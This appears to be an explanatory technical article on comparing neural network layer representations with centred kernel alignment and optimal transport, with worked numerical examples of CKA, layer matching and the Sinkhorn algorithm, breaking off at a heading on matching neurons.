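# Comparing neural network representations across models with centred kernel alignment and optimal transport

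## What is compared when two networks are compared

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer is a set of simple units, called neurons, and each neuron produces a number, called its activation, for each input. Training determines what a neuron responds to, so two networks that do the same job may compute different quantities, or the same quantities in a different arrangement. Their outputs alone do not show which, so researchers compare the activations. One widely used method, centred kernel alignment (CKA), gives a similarity score for a pair of layers. A newer method, optimal transport, gives a soft matching, in which a neuron or a whole layer of one network can correspond in part to several in the other.

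For both methods, the experimenter runs the same N inputs through both networks and records the activations at one layer of each. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a layer's *representation* as the resulting N × D matrix, where D is the number of neurons in the layer. Each row holds the layer's response to one input, and each column holds one neuron's responses to all N inputs, which neuroscientists call the neuron's tuning. The second network's matrix has rows for the same N inputs but can have a different number of columns, D′.

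Row 17 of both matrices comes from the same sentence or picture, but the columns don't correspond in this way. Neuron 17 of one network has no special connection with neuron 17 of the other, which may not even have that many neurons. Outputs are easier to compare because the column for "dog" means the same thing in two image classifiers. Inside the networks, only the shared rows link the two matrices, and there are two ways to use them. One is to tabulate how similar each pair of inputs is within each network and then compare the two tables, which are both N by N whatever the widths of the layers. The other is to treat each column as a list of N numbers and look for columns, or mixtures of columns, that rise and fall together across the two networks.

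Researchers often compare networks to find out whether they share concepts. A *concept* here is a property of inputs that people can name, such as "about chess", and that a researcher can read from a model's activations. A *concept label* is the name or description that someone attaches to a neuron, a direction or another feature of a model. Researchers usually read a concept with a *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained on activations to distinguish inputs that have the concept from inputs that do not. Single neurons are often hard to name because they respond to a mixture of things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns to represent activations using a few active features from a large set, and these features are often easier to name than neurons.

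### Getting one row per input

Language models split a text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and each layer produces a separate list of activations for every token rather than one row per input. Pooling turns these lists into one. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes three common rules: keep only the final token's activations, average each neuron over all tokens, or take each neuron's maximum over all tokens. Vision transformers cut an image into patches, which raises the same problem. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, averaged over tokens for 2,552 text prompts and over patches for 20,000 photographs. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, used the last token when they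 compared 23 language models.

Each pooling rule loses some information. If a property shows up in only one token of a 300-token passage, averaging divides its signal by 300. The maximum preserves such a signal, but it is more sensitive to outliers and can combine values from different tokens into a row that matches no actual token. The practical effect is less clear. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 19 pooling rules on three language models by training linear probes for 17 concepts and measuring how often a probe ranked a passage with the concept above one without it. Averaged over concepts and models, the mean scored 0.770, the last token 0.764 and the maximum 0.748, where 0.5 is guessing. These gaps are small partly because some concepts were easy to detect under almost any rule, while others, such as causation and hedging, could not be detected under any. On concepts of medium difficulty,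 the best rule scored 0.042 to 0.113 higher than the last token.

Results differ on how best to pool token activations into one vector. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that the mean and maximum behave alike, while the last token can be unstable. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the last token worked best on one task and the maximum on two others. No pooling rule is safe by default, and a similarity that holds under only one is somewhat suspect.

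Averaging over tokens also makes the comparison sensitive to text length. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, start from the observation that a layer's token activations tend to share a common direction. If each token's activations are that shared part plus noise, averaging over n tokens preserves the shared part while the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the averages of long texts lie closer together whatever the texts are about. In four models of computer code, the ratio of token counts alone explained 52 to 75 percent of the variance in how close other programming languages appeared to Python. This finding concerns the cosine between averaged vectors, and CKA on matched tokens showed far less of the effect. But two models given the same texts receive the same mix of lengths, which may account for a little of the similarity between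 their pooled rows.

*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) and *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) skip pooling and give every token position its own row. This keeps detail that pooling loses, but it requires the positions to correspond, which they do not when two models split the same text into different tokens.

The measured similarity of two models depends on the inputs used to compare them, so it describes the models only on those inputs. For example, a comparison using texts that never mention chess cannot show that two models treat chess differently. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, computed CKA between 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets and checked whether pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another. Similarity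 changed little between datasets for pairs that were very similar or very dissimilar on average, but changed considerably for pairs in between. The training objective mattered more for this consistency than architecture or size, and self-supervised models (those that learn from images without human labels) were the most consistent. Potter and colleagues compared language models on four sets of text and found relatively weak agreement between similarities on general prose and on school mathematics problems.

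### Which differences count

Two matrices can differ in every entry and still contain what most people would call the same representation. Each measure is therefore *invariant* to certain changes, meaning that they do not affect its result. Suppose an invented layer has two neurons, one that responds to chess and one that responds to cooking. A match report gives the activations (4, 0), a recipe gives (0, 1), and an article about the catering at a chess tournament gives (4, 1). The catering article is closer to the match report (distance 1) than to the recipe (distance 4).

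*Reordering* swaps the two columns, so the match report becomes (0, 4). This usually loses nothing of interest, because neurons are numbered arbitrarily. The exception is a layer whose columns have fixed meanings, such as a classifier's output layer. Under a measure that permits reordering, a classifier that always answers "cat" and one that always answers "dog" would count as equivalent.

*Rotation* replaces each neuron with a blend of the two. A turn of 45 degrees takes the match report to about (2.8, −2.8) and the recipe to (0.7, 0.7). Every distance and angle between inputs survives, yet there is no longer a chess neuron. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, object to rotation-invariant measures on this ground: many different sets of neuron tunings produce the same geometry, and the measures cannot tell them apart. Klabunde and colleagues give the case of word representations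 whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark", where a rotation destroys the meaning of the axes. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue for the invariance from the way networks learn. If the initial random weights favour no direction, training on rotated activations gives the same spread of outcomes as training on the originals, so the particular axes look like an accident. (Pooling complicates this slightly. Averaging over tokens gives the same result before or after a rotation; taking the maximum does not.)

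*Uniform rescaling* multiplies every activation by the same number, such as ten. It preserves angles and relative distances, so a comparison that ignores it loses only the overall magnitude, which few researchers mind. A related change adds a constant to each neuron's activations. Centring, a routine step, removes it by subtracting each neuron's mean activation.

An arbitrary *invertible linear map* can stretch some directions and shrink others, as long as the change is reversible. If we divide the chess neuron by four and multiply the cooking neuron by four, the three texts become (1, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 4). The catering article is now close to the recipe and far from the match report. Even this can reasonably be treated as no change, because if A is the map and W the weights of the next layer, replacing W with A⁻¹W cancels the map exactly and the network's output stays the same.

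Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons for rejecting invariance to all invertible linear maps. The first is a theorem that any measure with this invariance gives the same score to every layer whose matrix has full rank and which has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. This is because linear combinations of such a matrix's columns can reproduce any pattern over those inputs. A layer of 4,096 neurons read on 1,000 prompts has far more neurons than the theorem requires. The second reason is that the relative size of directions is informative, since networks trained from different random starts agree on which directions carry most of the variation. A measure with this invariance would score two networks that match only in the directions with the least variation as highly as two that match only in those with the most. Allowing each neuron its own scale, in addition to rotations, would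 lead to the same problems, because rotations and separate rescalings together generate every invertible linear map. CKA therefore lacks this invariance, although Mitra and Kumar mistakenly attribute it to CKA in passing.

### Scores and maps

CKA returns one number between 0 and 1 for a pair of layers. A high number indicates that the layers arrange the inputs similarly. *Unraveling Syntax* points out that the number does not identify which features the layers share. A researcher who has labelled a neuron "about chess" in one model cannot use it to find the neuron's counterpart in the other. Finding the counterpart requires a *map*, a rule that relates the columns of one matrix to the columns of the other.

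For two representations R and R′, orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation or reflection Q that makes RQ as close as possible to R′. Linear regression allows any weights in place of Q, so it fits more easily. Optimal transport between neurons returns a transport plan, a matrix that gives the share of each neuron in one representation matched to each neuron in the other. The table shows what each method returns and its invariances, as listed by Klabunde and colleagues and Kornblith and colleagues. In the table, "rotation" includes reflection and reordering.

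| Method | Changes with no effect on the result | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation analysis | Any invertible linear map; shift | Pairs of matched directions and their correlations |
| CKA | Rotation; uniform rescaling; shift | A score only |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Rotation; also shift and uniform rescaling if one centres and normalises first | A rotation and the remaining misfit |
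| Linear regression | Any invertible linear map of the predicting layer; rotation and uniform rescaling of the predicted layer | A set of weights, for one direction of prediction |
| Optimal transport between neurons | Reordering; also shift and uniform rescaling if one centres and normalises first | A transport plan and its cost |

How well a map fits also serves as a similarity score, whereas a map cannot be recovered from a CKA value. However, the optimisation returns a best-fitting map for any two matrices, even unrelated ones, and a flexible map can fit noise. Shah and Khosla therefore learn their maps on 80 percent of the inputs and measure the fit on the remaining 20 percent.

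Both approaches have forerunners outside machine learning. Neuroscientists comparing brain areas, individuals or species also lacked matching units. Representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues set out in 2008, addresses this by comparing tables of similarities between stimuli, and CKA is a method of this kind. Canonical correlation analysis is older. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Hotelling in 1936. It finds a weighted sum of the columns on each side such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The average of the correlations can serve as a score.

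### Networks of unequal depth

So far the comparison has involved one layer from each network, and someone has to choose the two layers. If both networks have 12 layers, pairing the layers in order is a reasonable guess, but a 12-layer and a 48-layer network have no natural pairing. Matching layers at the same relative depth, such as the sixth with the twenty-fourth, assumes that both networks spread their computation evenly across layers, which is one of the things a comparison should test.

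The standard answer is *greedy layer matching*: compute a score for all 576 pairs and give each layer of the first network its best-scoring partner in the second, without regard to the other layers. The outcome depends on which network comes first. Suppose that network A has two layers and network B three, with these invented scores:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| A2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

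When each layer of A is matched to a layer of B, both A1 and A2 match B2, leaving B1 and B3 unmatched. When each layer of B is matched to a layer of A, B1 matches A1, and B2 and B3 match A2. A1 is therefore paired with B2 only when matching starts from A. If one network has 12 layers and the other has 48, matching from the shallower network leaves at least 36 layers of the deeper one unmatched.

Khosla and Williams give an example with two small networks that have no neurons in common and a larger network that contains copies of both sets of neurons. If each neuron in the small networks is matched to its best partner in the large one, both small networks match the large network perfectly, even though they don't resemble each other. Shah and Khosla argue that wide layers can match many other layers in the same way, because they overlap a little with everything.

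Researchers who need one number for two whole networks must also decide how to combine the grid of layer scores. Potter and colleagues tried two rules. The first averages the scores over all pairs of layers. It gives the model phi-4 a similarity of only 0.92 with itself, because phi-4's early layers differ from its late ones. The second rule takes each layer's best match in the other network and averages these scores in both directions. Every model then has a similarity of 1 with itself, and the score no longer depends on which network comes first. For two Gemma models of different sizes, the first rule gives 0.106 and the second 0.288. The second rule still uses two lists of pairings that may differ, and each layer is still matched without regard to the others.

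## How centred kernel alignment scores two layers

CKA computes each score in a grid of layer comparisons by comparing two matrices in four steps. An invented numerical example illustrates each step, using four texts that differ in topic, form and language, and three layers, X, Y and Z, with two neurons each.

| Text | Topic | Form | Language | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | chess | question | English | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
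| 2 | chess | statement | French | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −1.5) |
| 3 | cooking | question | French | (−1.5, 0.5) | (−1.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 1.5) |
| 4 | cooking | statement | English | (−1.5, −0.5) | (−1.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −1.5) |

Each column is a multiple of one of three patterns over the texts, which have length 1 and are uncorrelated with each other. Topic is u₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, form is u₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 and language is u₃ = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2. X has the columns 3u₁ and u₂, a strong topic neuron and a weak form neuron. Y has 3u₁ and u₃, the same topic neuron but a weak language neuron instead of the form neuron. Z has u₁ and 3u₂, so it encodes the same two properties as X with their strengths swapped.

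### From activations to a score

The first step is to centre the columns by subtracting each neuron's mean over the inputs. The columns above already average zero, but those of a trained network rarely do, and a large shared offset would make every pair of inputs look similar. Kernel alignment began in 2001 without this step, as a way to choose a kernel (a function that scores how similar two inputs are) for a learning algorithm. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) added centring and gave a simple example of why it matters. Half the data points are at −1 and have one label, the other half are at +1 and have the other label, and the kernel is the product of two positions plus 1. This kernel separates the labels perfectly, but its alignment with them is only 0.707 without centring, compared with 1 after centring. On five real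 datasets, the centred score of a kernel correlated with its accuracy at 0.94 or more, while the uncentred score correlated at −0.45 on one of the five.

The second step is to compute the Gram matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ. In each matrix, the entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the layer's vectors for texts i and j. The first row of XXᵀ is (2.5, 2, −2, −2.5), and the first row of YYᵀ is (2.5, 2, −2.5, −2). In both layers, text 1 is most similar to the other chess text. The rows differ only in which cooking text is less similar to text 1, which is text 4 in X and text 3 in Y.

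The third step takes the inner product of the two Gram matrices by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives 81 for X and Y. Dividing this sum by (N − 1)² gives the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 for testing whether two sets of variables are independent.

*Normalise.* HSIC depends on scale: doubling every activation in X quadruples it. The last step removes this dependence by dividing by the geometric mean of each layer's HSIC with itself:

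CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y))

The factor (N − 1)² cancels. The inner product of XXᵀ with itself is 82, as it is for YYᵀ, so X and Y score 81/82, or about 0.99. X and Z score 18/82, or about 0.22. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, each treated as a list of N² numbers.

The same score also comes from comparing neurons instead of texts. Each entry of XXᵀ is a sum over the neurons of X, and each entry of YYᵀ is a sum over the neurons of Y. Doing the sums over texts first gives

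⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. YᵀX has one entry for every pair of neurons, equal to their covariance over the inputs up to a constant factor. Linear CKA is therefore

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

For X and Y, the only non-zero entry of YᵀX is the 9 between the two topic neurons, and its square is 81. For X and Z, ZᵀX has two non-zero entries, both 3, and their squares sum to 18. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so CKA runs from 0 to 1, unlike an ordinary correlation, which can be negative. The second formula can also save memory. With 20,000 inputs, a Gram matrix has 400 million entries, whereas the covariance table for two layers of 4,096 neurons has about 17 million. Kornblith and colleagues point out that linear CKA is the same as the RV coefficient, which statisticians have used since 1976.

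CKA normalises the inner product HSIC(X, Y), but this step is optional. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) uses the same inner product to compute a distance, HSIC(X, X) + HSIC(Y, Y) − 2 HSIC(X, Y), partly because this distance has an unbiased estimator and CKA has none.

### What a Gaussian kernel changes

A Gaussian kernel, also called a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, can replace the inner product as the measure of similarity between two inputs. It equals exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the inputs and σ is a bandwidth that the researcher chooses, so the score falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance grows. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance so that uniform rescaling still has no effect. A Gaussian kernel has no explicit columns to centre, so the researcher centres the Gram matrix K instead, replacing it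 with HKH, where H = I − 11ᵀ/N. For inner products, this gives the same result as centring the columns.

With a small bandwidth, only near neighbours affect the Gaussian CKA score. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) describes Gaussian CKA as a smoothed version of neighbourhood overlap, the share of nearest neighbours that an input keeps from one layer to another. With a large bandwidth, the Gaussian score approaches the linear one. Alvarez (2026), in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, gives the difference as order 1/σ², with σ measured in units of the median distance. The scores converge because exp(−t) is close to 1 − t when t is small. Centring removes the constant 1 and leaves the squared distances. Multiplying the centred table of squared distances by −½ gives exactly the centred table of inner products. The two scores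 start to agree once σ clearly exceeds the ratio of the largest distance to the median distance, so a dataset with outliers needs a larger bandwidth.

A Gaussian kernel can detect relationships that a linear kernel misses. Linear HSIC is zero whenever no neuron in one layer is linearly correlated with any neuron in the other, while Gaussian HSIC is zero only if the layers are independent. Kornblith and colleagues obtained similar results from both kernels in most experiments, though, and nearly everyone uses the linear one, according to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). The two kernels also lead to the same conclusion about the four texts. With a Gaussian kernel and σ set to 0.4 of the median distance, X and Y score 0.9998 and X and Z score 0.38.

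### The theorem about invertible maps

Kornblith and colleagues turned to CKA after proving that no measure invariant to every invertible linear map can distinguish between wide layers. Suppose s is such a measure, so that s(L, T) = s(LA, T) for any layers L and T and any invertible map A. Let L and M be layers with N inputs and p neurons, where p is at least N, and let both have rank N, meaning that no input's row is a linear combination of the other rows.

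To prove this, we construct a map that turns L into M. If p is greater than N, L has too few rows to be square, so we add p − N rows at right angles to the existing ones. This gives a square, invertible matrix L⁺, and the same procedure turns M into M⁺. The map A = (L⁺)⁻¹M⁺ satisfies L⁺A = M⁺, and the first N rows of this equation give LA = M, so s(L, T) = s(LA, T) = s(M, T). L and M would therefore have identical scores against any third layer even if L came from a trained network and M from a random number generator.

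Centring reduces the largest possible rank to N − 1, so the problem starts at N − 1 neurons, which is three for four texts. If X gained a faint language neuron and Y a faint form neuron, canonical correlation would give a perfect score.

The theorem does not apply when a researcher uses many more inputs than neurons, which is feasible for a language model because processing more text takes little compute. The case for CKA then depends on the other argument of Kornblith and colleagues, that the relative size of directions is informative. They add that training is sensitive to size, since gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. But the next layer's weights can undo any stretching, so a small direction may matter as much to the output as a large one.

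CKA keeps the relative variances of a layer's principal directions because the only linear maps that leave it unchanged are rotations, uniform rescaling and combinations of the two. For a rotation Q, (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so the Gram matrix is unchanged. For two layers of equal width, mean squared canonical correlation equals CKA computed after rescaling every principal direction to the same variance, which discards the relative variances. In convolutional networks trained from different random starts, CKA identified corresponding layers far more reliably than canonical correlation did.

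### How large directions dominate the score

A layer's centred activations break down into uncorrelated patterns over the inputs, called principal directions here, each of which carries some of the variance. Let aᵢ be the principal directions of one layer, scaled to length 1, with λᵢ the variance that each carries, up to a constant factor. Let bⱼ and μⱼ be the same for the other layer. Kornblith and colleagues show that

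CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (aᵢ · bⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

CKA and mean squared canonical correlation both sum the squared overlap (aᵢ · bⱼ)² over every pair of directions, one from each layer. CKA weights each overlap by the product of the two directions' variances. Mean squared canonical correlation leaves the overlaps unweighted and divides their sum by the number of neurons in the narrower layer.

In the example, every layer has one direction with variance 9 and one with variance 1. X and Y share only the topic direction, but its weight is 9 × 9 = 81 out of a possible 82. X and Z share both directions, but each is strong in one layer and weak in the other, so each has a weight of only 9 × 1 = 9. The table also gives normalised Bures similarity, which is the cosine of the angle that remains between two layers after an orthogonal Procrustes fit finds the best rotation between them.

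| Pair | Shared properties | Linear CKA | Normalised Bures similarity | Mean squared canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | topic | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| X and Z | topic and form | 0.22 | 0.60 | 1 |

CKA and canonical correlation rank the pairs in opposite orders. The second neuron of X shows exactly which texts are questions. A linear regression from the neurons of Y explains none of that difference, although a non-linear function could recover it here by multiplying the two neurons together. A researcher would therefore be wrong to infer from the score of 0.99 that X and Y contain the same concepts, because they represent form differently, or from the score of 0.22 that X and Z contain different concepts, because they share both properties.

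Making the strong direction stronger widens the gap between the two scores. Replacing 3 with k gives scores of k⁴/(k⁴ + 1) and 2k²/(k⁴ + 1). For k = 10, these are 0.9999 and 0.02. As k grows, the second score tends to zero, even though an invertible linear map still converts X exactly into Z.

Canonical correlation gives the more sensible result here because the example contains no noise. In a real layer, many of the weakest directions are noise, and canonical correlation gives each of them the same weight as the strongest direction.

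Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* that replacing one principal direction with noise of equal variance lowers the CKA between the original and altered data by about λₖ²/Σλᵢ², and the normalised Bures similarity by about λₖ/Σλᵢ. Here λᵢ is the variance along principal direction i, and k is the direction replaced. Changing X into Y replaces a direction that carries 10 percent of the variance, which lowers the Bures similarity by 10 percent but CKA by only 1.2 percent.

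To see whether the effect matters for real data, Cloos and colleagues adjusted random numbers step by step to raise their similarity to recordings from monkey brains. They tracked which principal directions the artificial data reproduced and how well a classifier could decode task variables, such as whether the animal was attending to colour or to motion. When they maximised CKA, the weaker directions appeared only at scores much closer to 1 than when they maximised a Procrustes-based score. On one dataset, CKA came close to 1 while the artificial data still encoded the task variable less well than the recordings did. In a further test on that dataset, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not the reverse. Data optimised to raise a score are unusual, and two trained networks may not differ in this way, but the experiment shows that a high CKA score alone cannot rule it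 out.

Kornblith and colleagues trained two networks from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and applied one network's Gram matrix to the principal directions of the other. The two Gram matrices acted alike only on the large principal directions. In the layer just before the output, the networks shared about ten directions, one for each class. A high CKA between these networks therefore mostly reflects agreement about the classes both learned to tell apart, and is little evidence that they agree on finer properties.

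A large direction can also lower the CKA between layers that share information. If X gains a third neuron equal to 9u₃, it keeps all its original content, but the CKA between the enlarged X and the original is 0.11. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives the same effect for irrelevant noise, which can lower the CKA between otherwise identical representations.

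### Reading a layer-by-layer heatmap

Researchers usually present the scores as a heatmap, with one network's layers along each axis and brighter colours for higher CKA. Networks with 12 and 48 layers give a 12-by-48 grid. If a bright band runs straight from the pair of first layers to the pair of last layers, layers at the same relative depth are the most similar. If the band bends, similar representations appear relatively earlier in one network than in the other. Where the band runs parallel to an axis, several layers of one network resemble a single layer of the other.

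When Kornblith and colleagues compared image classifiers of different depths, the extra layers of the deeper networks appeared to fit between those of the shallower ones. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) reports a similar pattern between two Llama-2 chat models of different sizes on programming problems, with the highest scores along the diagonal from shallow to deep layers.

*Lngram* (2026) measures how far the band shifts between a baseline language model and a version with an added memory module. It matches each layer of the modified version to the most similar baseline layers. In the middle of the network, the matches are about two to three layers deeper in the baseline, which *Lngram* interprets as a gain in effective depth. That interpretation is plausible, but the band would shift in the same way if a dominant direction merely appeared earlier in the modified version.

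Bright square blocks need more careful interpretation because many cells inside them have nearly equal scores, so the best match for a given layer may be little better than its neighbours. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) computed CKA between the layers within each of thirteen language models, which had 24 to 48 layers each, and found such blocks across architectures and sizes. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) traces the blocks in image classifiers to a single principal direction that carries a large share of the variance and persists from layer to layer. Removing this direction nearly eliminates the blocks, as the eigenvalue formula predicts. The layers inside a block still transform their inputs non-linearly. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) adds that a few dominant inputs are the same throughout a block,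 so a large bright region may depend on a few unusual examples.

Sometimes a block does mean that layers add little. Kornblith and colleagues found that in a network eight times the usual depth, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. To check this, they trained a classifier on each layer's activations and found that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

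Some patterns come from where in each layer the researcher records the activations. In a residual network, which adds each block's output to its input, Kornblith and colleagues found a grid pattern in which activations recorded after the addition resembled one another but those recorded inside the blocks did not. Transformers can show a checkerboard because their attention and feed-forward parts alternate. Recording at the same point in every block avoids both patterns.

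The colours are easier to interpret relative to one another than as absolute values. Cloos and colleagues found no threshold for a good score that held across measures and datasets, and having few inputs relative to neurons raises the score in every cell. The brightest cell can also mislead. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the maximum score in a grid tends to rise with the number of cells, even when the networks are unrelated, so comparing maximum scores favours deep networks.

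YᵀX has an entry for each pair of neurons, but CKA uses only the sum of the squared entries, so a bright cell does not show which neurons correspond. If we rotate X by 45 degrees, the single entry of 9 becomes two entries of about 6.4, whose squares still sum to 81. The topic neuron of Y now covaries equally with both neurons of X, and the score is still 0.99.

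## How optimal transport matches neurons and layers

CKA adds up a table of values for pairs of neurons to get one number. Optimal transport uses a similar table to match neurons. The same calculation can match layers, which make an easier first example because there are fewer of them.

### The cheapest plan

A transport problem starts with two sets of items. Each item has a fixed amount of mass, and each pair of items has a cost for moving one unit of mass from the first to the second. A transport plan Q lists how much mass moves between each pair. The plan is valid if no entry is negative, each row adds up to the mass of its source item, and each column adds up to the mass of its target item. The optimal plan is the valid one with the lowest total cost:

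⟨C, Q⟩ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼ

Khosla and Williams compare the items to warehouses. A sending warehouse may split its stock among several receivers, as long as it ships everything and each receiver gets exactly the amount it needs. For neurons and layers, the stock is called mass and is used only for bookkeeping. Each network has a total mass of 1, divided equally among its items.

Suppose network A has two layers and network B has three, with these invented costs, where a low cost means that two layers are similar:

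| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Each row of the plan must add up to 1/2 and each column to 1/3. This problem is small enough to solve by hand. All the mass that reaches a layer of B comes from A1 or A2, so only the difference between their two costs matters. Supplying B1 from A1 rather than A2 saves 0.6 per unit of mass. For B2 the saving is 0.1, and for B3 there is an extra cost of 0.6. A1 should therefore supply all of B1, which takes 1/3 of its 1/2, and send the remaining 1/6 to B2. A2 supplies the other half of B2 and all of B3:

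| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The total cost is 0.1/3 + 0.3/6 + 0.4/6 + 0.2/3, or about 0.217. Greedy matching from A's side pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B3, which leaves B2 unused. Greedy matching from B's side pairs B2 with A1, because that costs 0.3 and pairing it with A2 costs 0.4, so the result omits B2's nearly equal similarity to A2. Optimal transport gives one plan for both directions and splits B2 between A1 and A2.

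The total cost is a linear function of the plan, so at least one optimal plan lies at a corner of the set of valid plans. A corner plan for n source items and m target items has at most n + m − 1 non-zero entries, which is four in this example. Exact plans are therefore sparse. For networks of 12 and 48 layers, at most 59 of the 576 cells contain mass.

### The Sinkhorn algorithm

A common exact method for larger problems is the network simplex algorithm. Khosla and Williams give its running time as O(n³ log n) for two layers of n neurons. The Sinkhorn algorithm is usually faster, but it solves a slightly different problem, with an added term that rewards plans for spreading their mass. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transport and Merge*, write the problem as

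minimise ⟨C, Q⟩ − εH(Q), where H(Q) = −Σᵢ Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ(log Qᵢⱼ − 1)

H is the entropy of the plan, and ε is a positive number that sets the strength of the term.

The entropy term gives the solution a simple form. Let fᵢ be a Lagrange multiplier for the total of row i and gⱼ one for the total of column j. Setting the derivative with respect to Qᵢⱼ to zero gives Cᵢⱼ + ε log Qᵢⱼ = fᵢ + gⱼ, which rearranges to

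Qᵢⱼ = uᵢ Kᵢⱼ vⱼ, where K = exp(−C/ε)

with the exponential applied to each entry of C separately, uᵢ = exp(fᵢ/ε) and vⱼ = exp(gⱼ/ε). The unknowns are now one factor per row and one per column. To find them, the algorithm starts from K and multiplies each row by whatever factor makes its total correct. This upsets the column totals, so it rescales the columns next, which upsets the rows slightly, and so on until both sets of totals are right. With ε = 0.2, the first steps for the two networks are:

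| Stage | Row A1 | Row A2 | Totals still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.607, 0.223, 0.018 | 0.030, 0.135, 0.368 | rows and columns |
| Rescale rows | 0.358, 0.132, 0.011 | 0.028, 0.127, 0.345 | columns: 0.386, 0.258, 0.356 |
| Rescale columns | 0.309, 0.170, 0.010 | 0.024, 0.164, 0.323 | rows: 0.489, 0.511 |
| Rescale rows | 0.316, 0.174, 0.010 | 0.024, 0.160, 0.316 | columns: 0.340, 0.334, 0.326 |
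| Limit | 0.311, 0.178, 0.011 | 0.022, 0.155, 0.322 | none |

In this example, each round of one row step and one column step removes nearly half of the remaining error. The limit resembles the exact plan, but a little mass has leaked into the two cells that the exact plan leaves empty. The leak grows with ε:

| ε | Row A1 | Row A2 | Transport cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact plan | 0.333, 0.167, 0 | 0, 0.167, 0.333 | 0.217 |
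| 0.05 | 0.333, 0.167, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.167, 0.333 | 0.217 |
| 0.2 | 0.311, 0.178, 0.011 | 0.022, 0.155, 0.322 | 0.236 |
| 1 | 0.213, 0.172, 0.115 | 0.121, 0.161, 0.218 | 0.358 |
| Very large | 0.167, 0.167, 0.167 | 0.167, 0.167, 0.167 | 0.417 |

As ε grows, every cell tends to the product of its row and column totals, which is 1/6 here, and the costs affect the plan less and less. A plan that spreads each layer over many others may therefore result from a large ε rather than from anything in the networks. Whether a given ε is large depends on the scale of the costs, because multiplying all costs and ε by ten leaves K unchanged.

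A very small ε can make the algorithm divide by zero. Computers store single-precision numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ as zero. With ε = 0.002, the two entries of K in B2's column are e⁻¹⁵⁰ and e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁶⁵ and 10⁻⁸⁷. Both become zero, so the step that rescales the column divides by a total of zero. In double precision, this doesn't happen until ε falls to about 0.0004. The usual remedy is to store the logarithms of u and v and compute the sums without forming the tiny numbers. This avoids the division by zero, but the algorithm generally still needs more rounds as ε shrinks.

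The costs and the totals define what a comparison measures. Sinkhorn is only a solver, and a researcher can use an exact solver instead. The choice still affects the result, because the smoothed plan from Sinkhorn has a higher cost than the exact one. For example, suppose a layer consists of two uncorrelated neurons, and the cost is 0 between a neuron and itself and 1 between the two. The exact cost of matching the layer to itself is 0, but the Sinkhorn plan with ε = 0.5 has a cost of 0.12. Costs computed with different values of ε are therefore not comparable.

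### Matching neurons

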